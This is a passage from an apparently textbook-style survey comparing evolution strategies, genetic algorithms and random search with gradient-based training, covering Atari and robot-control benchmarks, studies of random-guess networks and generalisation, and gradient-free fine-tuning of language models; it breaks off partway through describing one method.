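Salimans and colleagues compared ES with A3C, a policy gradient method with a value function that plays many copies of a game in parallel, on 51 Atari games. ES trained on 1 billion frames per game, while the published A3C results used 320 million. The total computation was about the same because ES does only about a third as much per episode. With 720 cores, each game took about an hour. ES scored higher than A3C on 23 games and lower on 28. On most games, ES needed 3 to 10 times as much data to match A3C's final score.

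The count of 23 to 28 suggests two methods of similar strength, but the scores on single games were often far apart:

| Game | ES | A3C | A2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 11,200 | 106 | 1,357.6 |
| Venture | 760 | 19 | 0 |
| Breakout | 9.5 | 551.6 | 368.5 |
| Q*bert | 147.5 | 13,752.3 | 15,758.6 |

Salimans and colleagues ran A2C, a variant of A3C, themselves and tested it with the same procedure as ES. The results show the same pattern, so differences in testing can't explain the gaps. ES did well on some games where the policy gradient methods hardly scored, and it failed to learn some that they played very well. One possible reason is that a random change to the weights lasts the whole episode and can produce a consistently different way of playing, while random actions mostly produce small deviations from the current way.

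### How well "competitive" has held up

Salimans and colleagues called ES "competitive" with the reinforcement learning methods of the time. They compared it with TRPO, from 2015, and A3C, from 2016, so their results don't show how it compares with later methods.

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, rebuilt OpenAI's Atari version of ES and tested it on eight games. OpenAI had not released its code but gave them advice. Their results roughly matched the originals, including the weaknesses. On Breakout, three runs scored between 11 and 14 after the equivalent of one hour and between 14 and 26 after five. Results also varied greatly between runs. On Q*bert, where OpenAI had reported 147.5, the three runs scored 1,250, 1,400 and 8,275 after the equivalent of an hour.

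They then replaced ES with a simpler method from the 1970s. Each round made 798 disturbed copies of the network, kept the best 50, and moved the weights to a weighted average of those 50, without mirrored pairs or a modern optimiser. After five hours, the simpler method did significantly better than the rebuilt ES in 9 of 24 pairs of runs and significantly worse in 7. OpenAI's refinements were therefore not essential. At about the same time, researchers at Uber found that a genetic algorithm could also compete. The simpler method still averages many disturbances according to how well they did, with a weight of zero for the 748 discarded copies.

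The network had about 1.7 million weights, and the rebuilt ES tested 399 mirrored pairs per update. By the formula in the previous section, its estimates should have aligned with the true gradient by at most about 1.5%, yet all three runs reached the maximum score in Pong. Both methods often got stuck. In Seaquest, a submarine game, most runs learned to dive to the bottom and shoot left and right until the oxygen ran out. The simple method's best result came from Q*bert, where one run found a bug worth close to a million points. The same network failed to trigger the bug in 22 of 30 test games.

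More surprisingly, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) got competitive results without any hidden layers in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*. Each action was a weighted sum of the robot's sensor readings, and they trained the weights with mirrored random disturbances, much like ES. They divided each update by the spread of the returns, because late in training a small disturbance can make a walking robot fall, and the returns then vary wildly. This variation may also help explain why ES fell behind TRPO late in training on Hopper and Walker2d. They rescaled the sensor readings to a common range so that disturbances to different weights would affect the action about equally, and in some versions they ignored the directions that had scored badly.

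The table shows the timesteps, in millions, that each method needed to reach TRPO's final score from the earlier comparison.

| Task | Linear random search (Mania and colleagues) | ES | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 0.06 | 1.39 | 4.59 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.59 | 2.88 | 5.00 |
| Hopper | 2.00 | 31.6 | 4.56 |
| Walker2d | 8.14 | 37.9 | 4.81 |

Random search on linear policies needed 5 to 23 times less data than ES, and less than TRPO on three of the four tasks. On Humanoid it took about 12 to 17 core-hours, compared with around 200 for ES. TRPO was training a neural network, which is much more complex than a linear policy, so it is fairer to compare random search with a policy gradient method that also trains linear policies. Using published figures for such a method, Mania and colleagues found that random search needed fewer episodes on five of six tasks and slightly more on the sixth,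 Humanoid. They chose the best settings for each task using the same three random seeds whose results they reported, and during training they removed the reward for staying upright.

When Mania and colleagues repeated the training with 100 new seeds, about 70% of runs succeeded, except on Walker2d, where only 20% did. Some Humanoid runs learned to hop on one leg or walk backwards. Salimans and colleagues had seen similar gaits with ES but never with TRPO, and took this as a sign that ES explored better. Mania and colleagues saw these gaits as poor solutions in which the slower runs had got stuck. Both interpretations can be right, because a method that tries more varied behaviour will also find more poor solutions.

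Mania and colleagues saw their results as a criticism of the benchmarks. If a weighted sum of sensor readings can make a simulated human walk, few search directions matter in the tasks, and success on them is weak evidence about large networks. The title of the paper's conference version, cited in *Combining Evolution and Deep Reinforcement Learning for Policy Search* (2022), limited the claim to "static linear policies". On a small control problem with simple underlying equations, they found that estimating the equations from data and then calculating a good controller took orders of magnitude less data than random search.

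Newer gradient methods did better than TRPO. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a simpler successor to it, and soft actor-critic (SAC) stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly. Mania and colleagues compared their random search method with both, taking the PPO and SAC scores from published graphs. After 1 million timesteps, random search was ahead of PPO on three of four tasks, but on Walker2d it scored 894 and PPO about 3,500. Random search and SAC each scored higher on two tasks. SAC's largest lead was on HalfCheetah, where it scored about 11,500 after 10 million timesteps, against 5,024 for random search.

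In 2022 Allen and colleagues ran PPO and ES themselves, with the same network design, 50 million timesteps and ten seeds per task. They were trying to improve ES with a version that also learns from copies of earlier weights, so that no core has to wait and no result goes to waste. The scores are averages over the last million timesteps:

| Task | PPO | ES | ES reusing older trials |
|---|---|---|---|
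| Ant | 6,601 | 1,657 | 2,345 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,231 | 4,822 | 5,110 |
| Hopper | 2,063 | 1,813 | 3,393 |
| Walker2d | 5,815 | 1,720 | 2,496 |

PPO scored two to four times as high as ES on three tasks. On Hopper it scored slightly higher than ES but lower than the improved version of ES. Allen and colleagues concluded that there was "still a clear gap" between the two kinds of method. The gap may be smaller with better settings for ES, since they used a population of only 40 on every task except Ant and did not tune it for each task. Linear random search had reached 11,389 on Walker2d, almost twice PPO's score here, though that was the best of many settings on an earlier version of the task. It was therefore fair to call ES "competitive" on some control tasks, but the gradient methods of 2017 and 2018 had already made that less true in general.

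### Why gradient-based methods stayed dominant

ES makes poor use of data. After each update, standard ES throws away all its trials because they tested variations of the old weights. Methods such as SAC can learn from the same experience many times because, as Majid and colleagues explain, they learn how good actions are in a given situation, whichever policy produced the data. ES also reduces a whole episode to one number, so it ignores when rewards arrive. If a game gives points every few seconds, their timing shows which actions earned them. Ignoring the timing is an advantage only when rewards come so late that it shows little.

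When data is the bottleneck, adding computers doesn't make up for the extra data that evolution strategies (ES) needs. ES is fast when thousands of copies of a simulator can run at once, but a physical robot can make only one attempt at a time, and nobody has 1,440 robots to train on in place of 1,440 processor cores. Even when simulation is practical, ES needs inexpensive cores, because it used about as much computation as A3C on Atari, and running it on more machines did not reduce the total.

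Network size also matters. Policy gradients use backpropagation to calculate how each weight should change to make a good action more likely, so extra weights require more computation but few extra trials. ES has to find those changes by trial. Duplicated weights don't increase the number of trials it needs, but weights that give the network new abilities probably do. Researchers who wanted larger policies therefore had a reason to keep using policy gradients.

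ES kept some advantages that don't depend on data. It needs less memory than backpropagation, and it works on networks that have steps without a usable derivative or that run on low-precision hardware. Some of these advantages, along with its tolerance of a single late reward, have since led researchers to use it again for fine-tuning language models.

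## A genetic algorithm that keeps only the winners

A genetic algorithm learns only from its best trials, so it is much more like natural selection than evolution strategies (ES) is. In 2017 a team at Uber AI Labs used one to train networks with more than four million weights to play Atari games. Stanley and Clune (2017) announced this and related work in *Welcoming the Era of Deep Neuroevolution*, where they noted that many people thought efficient gradients were essential for training networks with millions of weights. Earlier results had given people good reason to think so.

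### Neuroevolution before 2017

Neuroevolution means training or designing neural networks with evolutionary algorithms. In *Training Feedforward Neural Networks Using Genetic Algorithms*, Montana and Davis (1989) trained a network of 126 weights to pick out interesting sonar signals, using 236 examples and a population of 50. The algorithm made each child either by changing all the incoming weights of two randomly chosen units or by crossover, which gave each unit the incoming weights of one of two parents. The genetic algorithm did clearly better in 10,000 trials than backpropagation did in 5,000 rounds, which took at least as much computation.

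Kitano (1990), in *Empirical Studies on the Speed of Convergence of Neural Network Training*, objected that nobody could repeat this comparison, because other researchers had neither the sonar data nor the backpropagation settings. He tested a genetic algorithm against a faster variant of backpropagation. In one task, a network with 164 weights had to reproduce 16 inputs after passing them through a layer of four units. The genetic algorithm needed 1,950 trials to cut the error to a tenth of its maximum, while the backpropagation variant needed about seven rounds. Counting a trial as half a round, as Kitano did, the genetic algorithm took about 135 times as much computation. It typically improved quickly at first and then slowed, because only lucky mutations could make the fine adjustments.

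Crossover also causes trouble in neural networks. Reordering the units in a hidden layer does not change what the network does, so three units A, B and C have six equivalent arrangements. If one parent has the order A, B, C and the other has C, B, A, their child can end up with C, B, C and lose A. According to *Training of Neural Networks by means of Genetic Algorithms*, Whitley claimed in 1991 that, because a network can have many such representations, genetic algorithms would not work on networks whose weights took more than 300 bits to encode. The paper disputes this claim.

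Stanley and Miikkulainen (2002), in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*, solved the crossover problem with a method called NEAT. It labels each new connection when it first appears, so that crossover can match connections with the same origin. NEAT starts with no hidden units and adds units and connections by mutation. It also groups similar networks into species that compete mainly among themselves, which gives a new structure time to improve. On a task of balancing two poles on a moving cart without knowing their speeds, NEAT needed 33,184 trials on average, while the best method with a fixed structure needed 169,466. On an easier version, 80% of runs failed when the networks could not grow. NEAT's solutions on the easier version had at most four hidden units, so it did well partly by keeping the number of weights small.

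In 2016 Morse and Stanley made neuroevolution more like ordinary training by scoring each generation on a small batch of examples instead of the whole training set. Their algorithm combined each network's score with earlier results to reduce the noise. *Limited Evaluation Evolutionary Optimization of Large Neural Networks* (2018) reports that the algorithm matched gradient descent on small datasets, with networks of up to 1,500 weights.

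### Mutation and selection, step by step

Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, deliberately used a very simple genetic algorithm, without crossover. On Atari games it worked as follows:

1. Create 1,000 networks with random weights.
2. Let each network play one game, and use its score as its fitness.
3. Keep the 20 best networks as parents.
4. Let the ten best play 30 more games each, and copy the one with the highest average into the next generation unchanged.
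5. Make 1,000 children. For each child, copy one of the 20 parents, chosen at random, and add a random number to every weight, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.002.
6. Discard the old generation and return to step 2.

The extra games in step 4 make it less likely that a network survives unchanged because of one lucky game.

Storing a thousand networks of four million weights each takes a lot of memory, and sending them between machines takes time. Such and colleagues stored each network as a list of random seeds, one for its initial weights and one for every mutation in its line of descent. Any machine can rebuild the network by repeating the mutations in order. A seed takes 28 bits, so after 300 generations the list takes about 1,050 bytes, compared with 16 million bytes for the weights at four bytes each. This method can't compress networks in general, because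 a network trained by gradient descent has no such list.

The genetic algorithm also avoids the slow weighted sum that ES needs for every update. It ran slightly faster than ES, taking about an hour per game on 720 processor cores or four hours on one powerful desktop computer.

### Results on 13 Atari games

Such and colleagues compared their algorithm with ES, A3C and DQN (deep Q-network). DQN trains a network by backpropagation to predict the future reward of each action, then mostly plays the action with the highest predicted reward. They also tried random search, which creates networks with random weights, never mutates them, and keeps the best.

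| Game | Genetic algorithm | Random search | ES | A3C | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 263 | 143 | 112 | 264 | 978 |
| Assault | 714 | 649 | 1,674 | 5,475 | 4,280 |
| Asterix | 1,850 | 1,197 | 1,440 | 22,140 | 4,359 |
| Asteroids | 1,661 | 1,307 | 1,562 | 4,475 | 1,365 |
| Atlantis | 76,273 | 26,371 | 1,267,410 | 911,091 | 279,987 |
| Enduro | 60 | 36 | 95 | −82 | 729 |
| Frostbite | 4,536 | 1,164 | 370 | 191 | 797 |
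| Gravitar | 476 | 431 | 805 | 304 | 473 |
| Kangaroo | 3,790 | 1,099 | 11,200 | 94 | 7,259 |
| Seaquest | 798 | 503 | 1,390 | 2,355 | 5,861 |
| Skiing | −6,502 | −7,679 | −15,443 | −10,911 | −13,062 |
| Venture | 969 | 488 | 760 | 23 | 163 |
| Zaxxon | 6,180 | 2,538 | 6,380 | 24,622 | 5,363 |

The genetic algorithm had the highest score on Frostbite, Skiing and Venture, and it beat each of the three established methods on six of the 13 games. With six times as many frames, it improved on every game and beat ES on eight, and A3C and DQN on seven each.

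These comparisons are rough. DQN trained on 200 million frames and the others on a billion, though DQN still took 7 to 10 days per game. The A3C scores come from games that began at positions from human play, which tests a network on situations it didn't train on. (The A3C scores for Kangaroo and Venture differ slightly from those in the previous section.) Such and colleagues tuned their genetic algorithm on six of these 13 games. They compared it with the original DQN, although much better versions already existed, because their genetic algorithm was a basic version too.

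On the Humanoid walking task, the genetic algorithm also produced a figure that could walk, but it took about 15 times as long as ES and did slightly worse. Such and colleagues couldn't explain why.

### What random search's success says about the games

Random search scored higher than DQN on three games, ES on three and A3C on six. In Frostbite, the player has to jump between moving rows of ice to build an igloo, then enter it. One random network built the igloo, went straight in, and did the same again on a harder level, scoring 3,620. The same network had a median score of 3,170 over 200 new games, so its first score wasn't just luck. The Frostbite score of 1,164 in the table is the median over several searches.

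If random networks can beat a trained one, the game is a poor test of how well the training method assigns credit. Good policies for Frostbite must be fairly common among random networks, since a search of about an hour found one. DQN, A3C and ES therefore scored low on an easy game. Such and colleagues suggest that these methods may have got stuck in poor solutions or followed noisy gradients. Random search avoids both problems because it samples networks without updating them.

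The other games are better tests. Random search scored 1,197 on Asterix, compared with 22,140 for A3C, and 36 on Enduro, compared with 729 for DQN. The genetic algorithm also beat random search on all 13 games, by a statistically significant margin on nine, so mutation and selection did improve the networks. But on Frostbite, Skiing and Venture, where the genetic algorithm beat all three established methods, random search also beat both DQN and A3C, so those results are weak evidence that the genetic algorithm can replace gradients on harder tasks.

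### How much selection tells the algorithm

We can measure the feedback from selection in bits, where each bit halves a set of equally likely candidates. The algorithm keeps 20 networks out of 1,000, or one in 50, so selection provides at most log₂ 50, or about 5.6, bits per parent. The true amount is smaller because a mediocre network can be selected after a lucky game.

Over 300 generations, this adds up to at most about 1,700 bits for the final network's line of descent. That network's seed list has about 8,400 bits, so most of those bits are random.

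The scores of all 1,000 networks contain much more information than the list of winners. There are about 3.4 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 networks from 1,000, so recording which ones won takes about 138 bits. Recording the full ranking, which ES uses, takes about 8,500 bits. Some of that is noise too, so ES doesn't necessarily get 60 times as much useful information.

The alignment with the gradient gives a better idea of what the extra information is worth. Suppose that all 1,000 networks are mutated copies of one parent with four million weights, and that the score changes in proportion to small changes in the weights. A random mutation then has an alignment with the gradient that varies around zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 0.05%. The top 2% of a normal distribution lie on average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, which gives the following:

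| Direction of the step | Expected alignment |
|---|---|
| One winner's mutation | 0.12% |
| Average of the 20 winners' mutations | 0.54% |
| Average of all 1,000 mutations, weighted by score | 1.6% |

The genetic algorithm uses single winners, so its steps are about 13 times less well aligned than ES's would be with the same trials. It loses a factor of about 4.5 because it doesn't average the winners, and a further factor of about 3 because it ignores the other 980 scores. ES also uses bad scores, which show which directions to avoid. The poorer alignment may partly explain why the genetic algorithm was so slow on Humanoid, although Such and colleagues did not test this explanation.

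Averaging has a disadvantage when the score does not change smoothly. Such and colleagues also trained networks to steer a robot through a maze with a narrow corridor. ES got stuck near the corridor in eight of ten runs. They think this was because ES moves towards a better average score, and most of the disturbed copies crashed into the walls, even if a few got further. A genetic algorithm can keep the few that get through, but theirs then got stuck in a dead end near the goal because the reward depended on the straight-line distance. DQN and A2C also failed. The only method that reached the goal was a genetic algorithm that ignored the reward and selected networks for ending up in places where few others had been.

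### Mutations that use the gradient

A random change to millions of weights often breaks a network that works. In Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), *Safe Mutations for Deep and Recurrent Neural Networks through Output Gradients*, the Uber team pointed out that some weights affect the output far more than others. Their example is a network with two separate outputs:

y₀ = 100 w₀x₀

y₁ = 0.1 w₁x₁

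If both inputs are 1, raising each weight by 0.05 changes y₀ by 5 and y₁ by only 0.005. A mutation size large enough for w₁ would therefore change y₀ far too much.

Lehman and colleagues solved this by dividing each weight's random change by the sensitivity of the outputs to that weight. The parent's own trial provides a set of inputs, and backpropagation calculates how fast each output changes with each weight on those inputs. The sensitivity s of a weight is

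s = √( Σₖ (average of |∂yₖ/∂w|)² )

where the average is over the inputs and the sum over the outputs yₖ. In the example, the sensitivities are 100 and 0.1. The same random draw of 0.05 now changes w₀ by 0.0005 and w₁ by 0.5, and both outputs change by 0.05. The calculation needs no extra trials of the task.

Computing the average of absolute values takes a separate backward pass for every input, so Lehman and colleagues also tried a faster version that adds up the derivatives with their signs. This can underestimate a weight's sensitivity, because positive and negative effects cancel. On a maze task, this version did no better than ordinary mutation with a network of 1,266 weights. But it succeeded significantly more often than ordinary mutation on the same maze with networks of 32, 64 and 101 layers, the largest of which had about a million weights. The maze doesn't need such large networks,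 so this shows that a genetic algorithm can change them without breaking them, but not that it can use their extra capacity.

Gradient descent uses the derivative of the error, while safe mutation uses the derivative of the network's outputs and discards its sign, so the derivative sets only how large each weight's change should be. Like ordinary mutation, safe mutation has no information about whether increasing or decreasing a weight would raise the score. But it can identify, before any trial, which changes would alter the network's behaviour too much.

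### Genetic algorithms on weights since then

Genetic methods have remained behind gradient descent where exact gradients are available. Aly, Weikersdorfer and Delaunay (2019), in *Optimizing Deep Neural Networks with Multiple Search Neuroevolution*, trained a digit classifier with 4.7 million weights by searching several regions of weight space at once. The classifier reached 90% accuracy using a thirtieth of the training images, but gradient descent reached the same accuracy in a seventh of the steps.

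Since 2025, researchers have mostly applied these methods to networks that already work. *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models* (2025) starts with several expert language models and changes only their LoRA weights, a small set of extra weights used to fine-tune a large model. Each member of the first population is a random mixture of two experts, and the algorithm then repeats crossover, mutation and selection.

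*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) treats all the weights of a small model as its genome. The model writes a program that loads the model's weights, mutates them and saves the result as a child, which then writes its own program. A mutation can therefore damage the child's ability to reproduce as well as its measured performance.

Language models can also propose the changes. *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators* (2026) calls ordinary mutation and crossover "uninformed" and a language model's changes learned proposals. Each of these changes takes far more computation than a random one, so it has to be much more likely to help. There is little evidence so far that this is true for weights. *Can Large Language Models Optimize Pretrained Neural Network Weights?* (2026) compared edits to an object detector's weights guided by a language model with edits chosen by a random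 policy on the same budget. The results differed by a few hundredths of a percentage point, and the language model showed no clear advantage, although some comparisons used only three runs.

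## Networks found by random guessing

Most comparisons so far have been about how many trials or how much computation a method needs to reach a given score. But two methods can reach the same score with very different weights, and the resulting networks may behave differently on inputs neither has seen. In that case, the gradient affects which solution the search finds as well as how fast it finds one.

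Large networks usually have far more weights than they need to fit their training data, so a huge number of weight settings fit it perfectly, including some that don't generalise, or work on new data. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are all you need*, used gradient descent with a "poisoned" loss to train small networks that fitted 11 training examples but failed on five test examples. Ordinary training rarely ends at such weights. The usual explanation is that gradient descent is biased towards solutions that generalise. Another possible explanation is that most weights that fit the training data generalise anyway, so almost any search that fits the data would do well.

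### Guess and check

To test the second explanation, we can remove the gradient. We draw all the weights at random and keep the network only if it labels every training example correctly. Chiang and colleagues call this "guess and check". It is blind in Campbell's strict sense, and unlike a genetic algorithm, it doesn't build on its successes. The networks that pass are a random sample of all the weight settings that fit the data, so their average accuracy on new images shows how well a typical fit generalizes.

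The number of guesses needed rises steeply with the number of training examples. Coin flips label n images from two classes correctly with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is 1 in 65,536 for 16 images and 1 in 4.3 billion for 32. Random networks can do worse than coin flips with very few images, because many of them give every image the same label, but they can do much better with more images. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) guessed networks that correctly classified up to 128 images of the digits 0 and 7, where coin flips would have needed about 3 × 10³⁸ attempts. The number of guesses still grows exponentially, so they kept to tasks with two classes and few images.

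### Similar accuracy at similar loss

Chiang and colleagues used LeNet, a small image-recognition network from the 1990s with more than 10,000 weights, and drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The network had to distinguish two classes of images, either MNIST digits or small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, given between 2 and 32 training images. LeNet can label every training image correctly and still get 10,000 test images wrong, so fitting the training images did not guarantee accuracy on new ones. The guessed networks were nevertheless about as accurate on new images as the trained ones, and much more accurate than linear models.

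Chiang and colleagues explained this with the volume hypothesis, which holds that weights that generalise well take up much more of the space of possible weights than those that don't. They also tried searches that improve a network step by step without gradients, including one that changes a single weight at a time. These searches could handle larger training sets and again reached similar accuracy. However, as Chiang and colleagues acknowledged, this doesn't test the volume hypothesis directly, because a step-by-step search doesn't sample all the solutions evenly.

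How similar guessed and trained networks are depends on how one compares them. A network that labels every training image correctly can still have a high loss if it scores the right labels only slightly above the wrong ones. Chiang and colleagues therefore rescaled the weights to a common size, sorted the networks by loss, and compared only guessed and trained networks with similar losses. According to their slides, gradient descent would have done much better without this sorting, because guessing mostly finds networks with higher losses.

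When networks are sorted by loss, guessed and trained networks with the same loss are about equally accurate. But if gradient descent regularly reaches low losses that guessing almost never reaches, the two methods still produce different networks.

### How often each solution turns up

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared individual solutions instead of average accuracy. They used two-class tasks and described each network by the list of labels it gave to a fixed set of test examples. Ten test examples would allow 1,024 possible lists. They trained between 10,000 and a million networks from different random starting weights, stopped each one as soon as it fitted the training data, and counted how often each list occurred.

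They then estimated how often guess and check would have produced the same lists. For this they used Gaussian processes, statistical models that describe exactly how a random network behaves if its layers are infinitely wide.

The two sets of frequencies agreed closely for three types of network, several versions of gradient descent, and data ranging from images to film reviews. The lists that fitted the training data differed in probability by up to hundreds of orders of magnitude, and the most probable ones were simple and had few errors. Mingard and colleagues concluded that networks generalise mainly because of their architecture, meaning the way a network turns weights into behaviour. The optimiser and its settings made smaller differences.

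Peleg and Hein object that the infinite-width approximation doesn't apply to practical networks. Mingard and colleagues also stopped most of their training runs at the first perfect fit, which leaves out any improvement from further training.

### Starting weights that stop the training early

Peleg and Hein repeated Chiang and colleagues' experiment and found a problem with the starting weights. They trained LeNet on 16 images, eight 0s and eight 7s, and tested it on 2,008 others. For each setting they collected 2,000 networks that fitted all 16 images. They also ran gradient descent from 500 guessed networks that already fitted the training images.

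| How the weights were found | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| Gradient descent from weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| Gradient descent from standard starting weights | 96.3% |
| Gradient descent from guessed networks | 95% |

Guessing and training gave almost the same accuracy with Chiang and colleagues' starting weights. With the smaller standard starting weights, the trained networks had an error rate of 3.7%, compared with 17.2% for the guessed networks.

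The size of the starting weights matters because of the shape of the loss. If m is the lead of the right label's score over the wrong one's, the loss for one image is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which falls at a rate of 1/(1 + eᵐ) as m increases. The rate is 0.27 for m = 1 and about 0.000000002 for m = 20. Peleg and Hein also tried drawing the weights from −0.2 to 0.2, and LeNet then trained properly. Drawing them from −1 to 1 instead makes them five times as large, and because LeNet has five layers of weights, its output becomes roughly 5⁵, or 3,125, times as large. As soon as the network labels an image correctly, m is then likely to be huge and the gradient close to zero, so gradient descent almost stops at the first weights that fit. Those weights may be only slightly better than a guess.

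Guess and check doesn't have this problem, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number changes the size of the scores but not which one is higher. Its accuracy was about the same for every range of starting weights.

The last row of the table is the most direct evidence that the gradient affects which solution the search finds. The guessed networks already labelled all the training images correctly and had an average test accuracy of 82.5%. Gradient descent then lowered the loss further and moved them to weights that generalised much better. These weights must be rare among all the weights that fit the training images, or guessing would have found them more often.

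Peleg and Hein also compared guessed and trained networks sorted by loss. The losses of fully trained networks were so different from those of guessed ones that few could be compared. After a single pass through the training data, the losses overlapped, and the trained networks were more accurate than guessed networks with the same loss.

The architecture still explains a large part of the result. Labelling 0s and 7s at random would give about 50% accuracy. Random networks that fit 16 images score more than 30 points higher on average, and gradient descent adds about 13 more. *Neural Redshift* (2024) explains the first gain by noting that ordinary networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions. The paper reproduced Chiang and colleagues' results with a different loss function, but could not do so with an "unbiased learner", an architecture without that tendency.

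### Width, depth and more data

Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the network to separate the effects of the architecture from those of gradient descent. An effect that shows up in guessed networks must come from the architecture, while one that shows up only in trained networks must involve the training.

Widening LeNet from 269 weights to 43,746 made the trained networks more accurate on MNIST. The accuracy of the guessed networks stayed about the same, as did the probability that a guess fitted the data. The wider trained networks also had larger margins, meaning that an image had to change more before its predicted label changed. So the benefit of extra width came from gradient descent. The same pattern appeared in two other architectures and on CIFAR-10, except that the guessed LeNets improved slightly on CIFAR-10 when first widened.

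Adding layers had the opposite effect. The guessed networks became less accurate, and the trained ones either became less accurate or stayed the same. Peleg and Hein attribute this to the architecture but warn that the result may hold only for such small training sets, since deeper networks are known to do well with enough data.

The number of training examples may also explain why studies of the volume hypothesis have reached different conclusions. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, note that the studies for and against it used training sets of different sizes. They tested sizes in between on binary networks, whose weights can take only two values. They estimated how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy, using a sampling method from physics instead of guessing until a network fitted the data. The method is a random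 walk biased towards rarely visited outcomes. Gradient learning generalised better than random sampling, but its advantage generally shrank as the training set grew. One plausible reason is that each extra example rules out more of the bad solutions, leaving fewer for a random sample to include.

### ES and weights that tolerate disturbance

Guess and check samples evenly from all the solutions, but ES, like gradient descent, is more likely to find some than others. With a large σ, ES tends to find weights that score well on average when randomly perturbed.

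Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, showed how the size of the random disturbances affects evolution strategies (ES) on toy problems with two weights. In one, the score rises towards a peak, but a small area around the peak scores zero. With small disturbances (σ = 0.002), ES stopped at the edge of this area, as a gradient method did. With larger ones (σ = 0.16), it settled in the middle. The undisturbed weights score zero there, but many of the disturbed copies land in the high-scoring region around it.

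ES with a large σ stopped partway along a path of high scores that narrowed towards the best point, because too many of its copies fell off the path. The gradient method followed the path to the end. In another problem, a strip of zero scores separated the start from better weights. ES with σ = 0.18 crossed the strip because some of its copies landed on the far side and scored well. When there were no better weights beyond the strip, ES stayed where it was.

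Lehman and colleagues then looked for the same effect on the Humanoid walking task, using a network of about 167,000 weights. They trained ten networks with ES, ten with a genetic algorithm and ten with the policy gradient method TRPO, all to a score of about 6,000. They made 1,000 copies of each network, disturbed every copy with σ = 0.02, the setting ES had used in training, and let each copy walk 100 times. They measured robustness as the median score of the copies divided by the score of the undisturbed network, so 0.5 means the typical copy does half as well.

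The ES networks were significantly more robust than those from the other two methods (p < 0.01). The TRPO networks were significantly more robust than the genetic algorithm's, even when the genetic algorithm's networks received disturbances only a ninth as large, the same size as the mutations in their training.

The test favoured ES, which had optimised its networks to withstand this kind of disturbance. It shows that networks with equal scores can respond very differently to changes in their weights, but not that the ES networks were better at anything else. Lehman and colleagues suggest that the ES networks might also cope better with noise in the environment, or need less numerical precision to store, but they didn't test either idea.

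The most and the least robust networks both came from evolutionary methods, so the result also doesn't separate gradient-based methods from evolutionary ones. A genetic algorithm can favour robust weights indirectly if mutation rates are high and no network passes unchanged into the next generation, because a parent with fragile weights then has mostly broken offspring.

### Why large models are out of reach

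Guess and check can't train a large language model, because the chance of randomly drawing weights that predict billions of words well is practically zero. Language models also don't usually fit their training text perfectly, so it is unclear which networks would count as passing the check.

Extrapolating from the small experiments doesn't settle the question either. Pakman and colleagues' results suggest that the difference between trained and guessed networks shrinks with more data, while Peleg and Hein's suggest that it grows with width. Large models have more of both, and neither study shows which effect would be larger. Lehman and colleagues' robustness result depends on σ and comes from a single task and a network of 167,000 weights, so it doesn't show whether ES would find unusually robust weights in a model with billions.

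Random guessing is practical for large models only near weights that gradient descent has already trained, where good solutions to particular tasks can be common.

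## Fine-tuning language models without backpropagation

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability for each possible next token. Pretraining adjusts its weights by gradient descent on a huge amount of text. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to a particular task, usually with far less data. Since 2023, several groups have fine-tuned models with billions of weights using only random changes to the weights and scores for the resulting models.

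### MeZO: two forward passes per step

The first motive was to save memory, because backpropagation has to store intermediate results that can take up more memory than the weights of a large model.

Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, introduced a method called MeZO, a memory-efficient zeroth-order optimiser. Each step draws one random direction ε and runs the model twice on the same examples, once with the weights θ + σε and once with θ − σε. If the two losses are L₊ and L₋, the update is

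θ ← θ − α × (L₊ − L₋) / 2σ × ε

MeZO is ES with a single mirrored pair. A simple implementation would double the memory by storing the random perturbation ε, which has as many numbers as the model has weights. MeZO avoids this by changing the weights in place and regenerating ε from its random seed when needed, much as the genetic algorithm for Atari games stored its networks as lists of seeds.

Compared with fine-tuning by backpropagation, MeZO cut memory use by a factor of up to 12 and GPU-hours by up to half. It can also optimize accuracy directly, even though accuracy changes in jumps and has no usable gradient. According to *OAT-Rephrase* (2025), MeZO came within one percentage point of full fine-tuning on 7 of 11 tasks.

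Zeroth-order methods had been predicted in theory to be "catastrophically slow" for large models, as Malladi and colleagues note. In a model with a billion weights, one random direction has an expected alignment with the gradient of about 0.003%. Malladi and colleagues attribute MeZO's success to adequate pretraining and to prompts that put the task into words. MeZO is still slow, though less so than theory predicts. In the 2026 conference paper *CurvZO*, Wang, Chen and Tang describe the convergence of zeroth-order fine-tuning as typically "slow or unstable" and try to improve it by perturbing only the most informative weights.

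### Thirty copies of a model with billions of weights

MeZO's tasks came with correct answers that the model could learn to imitate. In many newer uses of fine-tuning, the model writes its own answer and receives a reward if the answer is right. The standard methods for this, including PPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), are policy gradients, which treat each token as an action. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question, and backpropagation makes the tokens of the better-than-average answers more likely.

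An answer may contain hundreds of tokens and earn a single reward at the end, so it resembles the long episodes in which ES has an advantage over random actions. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, accordingly tried ES on models with up to eight billion weights, and disturbed all of them. Each round works as follows:

1. Make 30 copies of the model and add a small random number to every weight of each copy.
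2. Let every copy answer the same training questions, always choosing its most probable next token, so that only the weights can cause differences between copies.
3. Give each copy one score for all its answers, then subtract the average score of the 30 copies and divide by their standard deviation.
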